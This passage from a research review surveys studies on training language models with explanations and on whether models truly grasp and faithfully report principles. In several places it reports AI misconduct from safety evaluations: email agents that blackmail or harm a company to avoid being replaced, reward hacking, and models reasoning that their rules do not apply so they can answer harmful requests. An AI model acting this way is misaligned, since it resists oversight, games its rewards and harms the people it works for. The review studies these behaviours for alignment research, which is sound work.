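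Claude's extended thinking was off in all these datasets, so the reasons are free-text explanations in the response that the user reads, not a reasoning trace.

The first set of transcripts already included some explanations, so adding them may not fully explain the drop from 15 to 3 percent. In one, Claude refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity." The extra instruction may also have changed what Claude did besides refusing. In a sample response written with that instruction, Claude plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

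The rewriting step has a similar confound. After Claude drafts its advice, a new copy of the model reads the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrites the response to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. The unrewritten advice presumably also gave reasons, so including reasons was not enough. Rewriting may have produced better reasons, but it could equally have improved the recommendations or the tone. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers would have to keep each recommendation fixed and remove or swap the reasons, as others did in the tests with shuffled explanations. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a test.

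Anthropic also ran the study on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work differently elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* gives some outside support. Advice-style conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash on all four safety tests, each of which differed in some way from the training data. But Google DeepMind did not compare versions with and without reasons either.

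### One set of examples, several possible rules

Google DeepMind wrote training examples in which the model asks for clarification when a request is unclear. The trained model began to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example fit the intended rule, but every example also fit the simpler rule of always asking for clarification.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses explanations to choose between such rules. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on examples. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

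The main example in *Model Spec Midtraining* uses fine-tuning data that expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could come from a liking for affordable things or for American things. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each reason and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. The documents released with the paper include a review of a Californian Monterey Jack, written as if by Llama. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples.

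The researchers tested the two models on subjects the examples did not cover. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four seeds. Each reason is a conceptual explanation, since a preference for affordable things, for example, applies to clothes as well as cheese.

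Bayes' rule shows why the documents can do something that more examples cannot. If A is the rule "prefer affordable things" and B is "prefer American things", then

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)] · [P(A) / P(B)]

Both rules predict the cheese examples equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however many examples there are. The outcome depends on the second ratio, the prior odds, which the documents change. The formula suggests that reasons matter most when the examples fit several rules, although a neural network does not calculate it. The examples were ambiguous in the same way for the agents that learned to pick the odd object out and for GPT-3 with its planted cues, and explanations helped both.

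### Repeating the cheese experiment

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, reconstructing the data and scoring code that Li and colleagues had not released. They point out that documents about a pro-American Llama could make a model more pro-American without any cheese examples. If the documents affect what the model learns from the examples, the two together should do more than the sum of their separate effects. With T as the strength of the value in the model's answers, the extra effect is

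T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose T is 50 percent with neither examples nor documents, 50 with examples only, 60 with documents only and 75 with both. The extra effect is 75 − 50 − 60 + 50 = 15 points. The table gives the measured values in points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
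| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. The effect is probably real, since it averages about 6 points and seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, while none lies below. But it is unreliable, appearing in Llama only for America and in Mistral Nemo only for affordability. Each condition also has only one seed, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

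A positive value can also be misleading. OLMo gave more pro-American answers after the documents alone than after the documents and the cheese examples. Its value of 9.2 is positive only because the cheese examples on their own made it less pro-American.

### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to prevent harmful behaviour, in tests much like Anthropic's. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can harm the company or its staff to avoid replacement. The spec explains, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with written reasoning. According to a reply in the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, these tests used models that already had instruction training, while the cheese experiment started from a base model.

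Baines and colleagues measured the released models' misalignment rates again. Each cell gives the rate Li and colleagues reported, then the new measurement, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 68 / 67.4 | 54 / 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 48 / 47.9 | 14 / 14.0 |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5 / 3.3 | 7 / 10.7 |

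The documents made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, their advantage over fine-tuning alone shrank from 7 points to about 3 in the new measurement. Li and colleagues also found that with enough fine-tuning examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment without the documents.

These figures still do not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the spec. Li and colleagues came closer by comparing three specs with the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the length of the second. They produced the same amount of training text from each spec.

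Adding subrules and adding values both reduced misalignment, most clearly in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with values. Qwen3 did it in 6, 2 and 0 percent. So explanations helped beyond the effect of added length, at least with this kind of misuse, but more detailed rules were also a workable alternative.

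Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) found no such advantage. They gave three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b different constitutions, again with five shared rules. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, and another said to follow them because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America, for example on the grounds that American AI can succeed only if the world trusts it. After training with documents, examples and rewards for following the constitution, the three models behaved similarly.

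The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. All three models learned to answer these requests about equally often. In 92 percent of their answers, the reasoning included an argument that the model's rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for a gpt-oss-20b without the earlier training. Such arguments were about as common in the model with the American rationale as in the other two.

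The two results may differ because the reasons differed in quality. Li and colleagues explained each rule in its own terms, while national loyalty is a strained reason for honesty or for avoiding harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### Examples that contradict the reasons

The Bayesian account predicts that reasons lose their influence once the examples favour another rule. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow a charter that spreads the work fairly, and another copy on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then gave both copies 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price led to the same choice.

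When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the first model followed the charter in 90 percent of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 92 percent. The documents thus almost entirely determined what the models learned from identical examples. But when the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13 and 46 percent.

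This result is less surprising than the 2 percent makes it seem, because the other 98 percent contained no information about which motive was right. For example, the documents might make the charter rule 100 times as probable as the price rule. If the rules conflict, a clerk who follows the charter might make the cheaper choice by mistake 5 percent of the time, and a clerk who follows the price might make it 95 percent of the time. Each example of the cheaper choice in a conflicting case would then divide the odds in favour of the charter rule by 19, so two examples would reduce them from 100:1 to about 0.28:1. Real training data contain mistakes, so a developer can't count on reasons to outweigh them.

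In conversation, the charter model described and endorsed the charter about as much after the contrary examples as before. Training on reasons kept more of its effect in the email-agent tests. With 2 percent contrary examples, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 percent if it had trained on the documents, but reached 65 percent if it had not.

An association from pretraining can also override a reason. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to earn a reward without doing the task. Models that learn this can start to misbehave more generally. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that gave a harmless reason for reward hacking, namely that it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The trained model defended this view even when challenged.

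When the model learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it nevertheless became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. A prompt during training that called hacking acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. Documents also worked when they linked hacking to ethical views that the model did not already associate with it. They could create a new association but not replace an existing one, and the model's statements about hacking did not reveal the difference.

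### Survival of later training

The evidence also conflicts on how long the effects last. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories that portray well-behaved AI systems and narrate the characters' reasons. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

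OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a model similar to o4-mini, trained on about 340 million tokens of scenarios in which AI systems choose the right action and the text explains why. After reasoning training, the model behaved no better on realistic agent tests than models trained on scenarios of bad behaviour or on no scenarios. The scenarios of bad behaviour also included explanations, so the experiment tests the effect of such documents in general, not of the reasons in them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage from training on documents promoting compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

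Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, in line with the documents, whereas OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

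## Whether models can explain at a conceptual level

The model that Jose and Stastny trained could defend a harmless view of reward hacking but behaved according to a different one. Explanations can also fail in other ways, so researchers have to check separately whether an explanation is true and relevant, whether it states the general principle, and whether it reports what caused the model's answer.

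In the copper question, "Copper is an element" is true but irrelevant. "Tom was holding the block when it got hot" is true and relevant, but it describes only a single case. "Copper is a good thermal conductor" states the principle. A model could still write that last explanation even if it chose the answer about burnt fingers only because texts about fire often mention burns.

People can judge whether an explanation is true and relevant by reading it. Testers have to give the model new cases to find out whether it has grasped the principle. To find out what drove the answer, they have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision.

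### Human ratings since GPT-3

Du and colleagues' raters accepted 20.0 to 26.5 percent of GPT-2's explanations. GPT-3 did much better on other datasets without any fine-tuning. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* describes a 2021 experiment in which GPT-3 received the correct answer and 8 to 24 worked examples, then explained 250 questions from each task. Three crowdworkers compared each explanation with a human-written one from an existing dataset. The table shows their preferences in percent, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

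| Human dataset | GPT-3 preferred, prompt examples from the dataset | GPT-3 preferred, prompt examples by the researchers | Human text preferred, prompt examples by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 | 78.9 | 7.2 |
| ECQA | 34.4 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 | 40.7 | 49.6 |

Raters also judged the explanations one at a time. GPT-3's explanations were grammatical and mostly factual but added little new information. All three raters accepted 46.3 percent of them for CommonsenseQA and 31.5 percent for textual inference. When GPT-3 made four more attempts at each question, all three raters accepted at least one explanation for 79.5 percent of CommonsenseQA questions and 51.2 percent of textual inference questions.

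Raters' acceptance of an explanation correlated 0.31 with its grammar and 0.25 with its generality, but only 0.05 with whether it added anything new. Explanations could therefore have a high acceptance rate even if they mostly restate the question.

Two years later, *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* tested GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models on the e-CARE task. Raters accepted 82 to 85 percent of the models' explanations, close to the 89.5 percent of human explanations that Du and colleagues' raters had accepted. With 100 explanations per model, GPT-4's 85 percent has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its gap from the human rate could be due to chance.

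LLaMA 7B and FLAN-T5 11B, which the researchers fine-tuned on e-CARE's explanations, reached only 63 and 66 percent. They matched the reference wording far more closely than GPT-4, with BLEU scores of about 40 compared with 6.5, but they often repeated the events or added an uninformative remark. Like GPT-2, they had learned the form of an explanation better than its content. However, the models differ in too many ways to attribute their weaker results to fine-tuning.

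Newer models are rated close to the top of the scale. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three annotators rated models' plausibility at 2.92 out of 3 on average before any special training, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews similar findings and gives reasons to distrust them. Models tend to flatter and agree with their readers, laypeople and experts look for different things, and comparing an explanation with a single human one penalises other valid explanations.

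### Explanations as help for another model

Cetin and colleagues rewarded explanations that made a solution easier for a student model to predict. Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations explained*, used a similar idea to evaluate explanations. One model explained a known relation between two sentences, and another model then predicted the relation using the explanation as a hint. For the e-CARE dataset, the second model predicted whether one event caused the other.

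Three readers averaged 50 percent accuracy on e-CARE without explanations and 59 percent with human-written ones. Their average rose to 68 percent with explanations from Gemma, 75 percent with explanations from Llama 3, and 89 percent with explanations from a small DeepSeek reasoning model.

This does not show that small models understand causes better than people do. The models had the right answer when they wrote their explanations, and although Zaninello and colleagues masked words such as "yes" and "no", some label leakage probably remained. The DeepSeek model's texts raised accuracy to 61 percent even when the prompt asked for an argument against the right answer, partly because the model reasoned about the question first and ran out of space. The test also puts the human explanations at a disadvantage, since a reader can't tell from "copper is a good thermal conductor" which of two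 events came first.

Zaninello and colleagues compared accuracy with a newer version of the causal strength measure behind CEQ. The two correlated at 0.54 to 0.90 on the four datasets. But on e-CARE the human explanations scored highest on the measure, at 0.85, even though readers did worse with them than with any model's argument for the right answer.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers often take a correct definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this inference is valid. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives 1 for a valid use and 0 for an invalid one, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

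if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly as well as write bad haikus, so asking for the definition reveals the error. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do. It could then correctly answer every question we would use to test a person's understanding and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

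Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Range across models | Answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
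| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | About 28 |
| Generate | Construct a game in which certain players have a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40 |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that guessing would score 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the results. However, the post halves all three rates, while the paper describes the doubling only for classification.

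The post's other objections are stronger. Students do memorise definitions they cannot apply, and the experiment has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not measure how often people fail. They also tried a stricter keystone, requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it predicted further success only slightly better. The labels for psychological biases are also open to dispute, since they are experts' readings of 40 Reddit posts.

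In another test, the models wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged it without seeing the original request. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted themselves about 31 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Despite this consistency, R1 misapplied concepts about as often as the other models.

### A retest with newer models

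The closest retest uses grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of the 32 concepts. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adds five tests of the same rule. The model must write the rule as a program, sort valid from invalid examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

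GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 percent of 400 puzzles in the ordinary format. These three models and two others each passed all five tests on 21 to 58 percent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 percent of 50 newly written puzzles.

Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. A comparison on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had previously passed in full better indicates the gap between stating and applying a rule. Running the five different tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, while running a single test five times did so in 20.2 percent. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability.

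Beger and colleagues emphasise that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 percent of the time. But a wrong answer almost has to contradict a correct program, so this number is weak evidence of a special kind of failure. The order of difficulty had also changed since the earlier experiment, and stating the rule was now one of the hardest tests, partly because a program had to work on hundreds of grids.

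### Scoring the principle separately from the answer

A more direct approach is to ask for the answer and the principle together and grade each. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle tests one concept, such as top and bottom. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that encodes their colour, and removing the first two, which fits the examples but misses the concept.

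When the models read the grids as text and could run programs, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 percent for people. The comparison with people is imperfect because people saw the grids as pictures, and Beger and colleagues could not classify 19 percent of the rules people gave for correct answers.

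When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the accuracy of the models' output grids understated their ability to identify the intended rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5 percent and produced the right grid for 5.8 percent.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on 1,600 puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids, and graded only the grids. The most accurate model got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids for more than 24 percent of the puzzles. If success on each grid were independent, a model with 63.5 percent accuracy would solve all ten only 1 percent of the time, so the models had evidently learned some rules well and others badly. The models' internal representations were more similar for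 puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or removal, than for puzzles that shared a higher-level concept, such as inside and outside.

In the sciences, a principle often determines whether a standard method applies. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) pairs ordinary calculations with traps, in which the usual formula no longer holds. On traps based on problems the model could solve, the weakest of nine configurations failed 36 percent of the time and the strongest failed 3 percent. A correct description did not always lead to a correct calculation. In one case, a model correctly described a quantity in its comments as an average over a layer, but its program used it as a flow at the surface.

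Models show a similar gap in mathematics. In *CORE* (2025), models that failed an exercise could usually still recite the concept it tested, as GPT-4o did with the Rational Root Theorem.

Even with definitions, models are less reliable than one would expect from the 94.2 percent. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models judged definitions, some of them subtly falsified. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. In some traces, the model filled in the missing part of the definition, and in others it noticed the problem and then dismissed it. Since many of the false definitions were still plausible, people might have accepted some of them too.

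### Proofs that few people can read

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme case of a correct answer without a readable explanation. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof consists of millions of lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

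Alpöge did not release a paper in ordinary language, saying he could not have produced a readable one. He first gave its length as over 250,000 pages, then said that was a joke. According to Landymore, the real figure is about 60,000 pages.

In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics criticises AI companies for putting technical validity above clarity and understanding, and says that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof document. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be shareable and intelligible and give people insight, though they acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Their argument is about the purpose of a proof and does not cast doubt on the theorem.

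Proofs in prose can also be hard to follow. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes an AI's proof that solved their open problem. They say the proof is well written on the surface but gives little intuition and is full of new notation. They suspect most human mathematicians would have stopped at some point to look for a simpler way.

These cases show that a model can find a proof without giving people the idea behind it. Explaining the idea is a separate task, and the cases do not show that a model would fail at it if asked. Members of the Lean community (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, had earlier discussed a proposal for keeping proof and explanation together, so that contributions to mathematics would still provide understanding when a machine writes the proof.

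### Training models to report what drove their answers

Reading an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful. If a model attributes its verdict on a text to the word "hate", a tester can remove the word and see whether the verdict changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built training data from this test. For a text x and the model's own prediction ŷ, they measured the influence of each word w as

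I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blanked out)

Doi and colleagues trained two versions of Tulu-2, which is based on LLaMA-2, to name the most influential word in each text, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the prediction would change. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for "I hate waking up early" and 0.3 once "hate" is blanked out, the influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.6.

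The table shows what share of the 13-billion-parameter version's explanations passed the test when it judged the sentiment of short texts.

| Form of explanation | Before training (%) | After training on correct labels (%) | After training on explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| Blank it out | 11.0 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Replace it | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 |

Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models, three tasks and three forms. Training on one form also improved the others, and for one form the gain extended to tasks the model had not trained on. Most explanations still failed, but removing a single word often leaves a prediction unchanged, and even the training explanations passed only 30 to 44 percent of the time. These explanations are also far from conceptual, since a faithful one for the copper question might be just the word "fire".

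In 2026, researchers moved on to surprising behaviour in realistic conversations. An AI agent searched for it and edited the prompts until it found the cause. For example, one model kept misreading the range of a simple function, and the error nearly disappeared when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained two Qwen models on thousands of these findings, either to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour or to explain the behaviour in their own words.

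Training on predictions worked for both models in every setting, including tests with planted hints, which the training data did not target. Training on written explanations carried over clearly in only one case. The larger model, with 397 billion parameters, became better at reporting that a hint had influenced it, with its score rising from 0.59 to 0.68 (guessing scores about 0.5).

One way to test a written explanation is to check whether people can predict the model's behaviour from it, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* calls counterfactual simulatability. When other models made the predictions instead of people, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse.

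The improvement also did not seem to come from introspection. A Llama model trained on Qwen3-8B's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did after the same training. Both models had apparently learned Qwen3-8B's tendencies from examples of its behaviour.

### Better explanations and better answers

Across models, answers and explanations mostly improve together. On e-CARE, GPT-4 beat GPT-2 in both. In the ConceptARC experiment, the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, so a better rule would often have meant a better answer. But more capable models tend to be better at everything, so this pattern alone doesn't show that improving the explanations would improve the answers.

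*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* gives evidence that a model's ability to explain causal links can diverge from its ability to judge whether they exist. GPT-4 chose the right e-CARE option 84.5 percent of the time. When it had to judge each option separately, it recognised 84.8 percent of the true causal links but rejected only 57.5 percent of the false ones. The older text-davinci-003 rejected 86.4 percent of the false links, although raters liked its explanations about as much as GPT-4's. One likely cause of GPT-4's weakness with false links is that ordinary text describes causal links far more often than it mentions their absence. The explanation task doesn't test this weakness, because it only gives the model true links to explain.

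Experiments that changed explanations through training found little improvement in answers. Doi and colleagues made explanations more faithful without significantly changing accuracy. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, training explanations to match the parts of the input that drove the answer left accuracy the same or slightly higher, and plausibility barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.88. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together. In the dementia experiment by Su and colleagues, learning to write medically sound explanations before answering made predictions worse.
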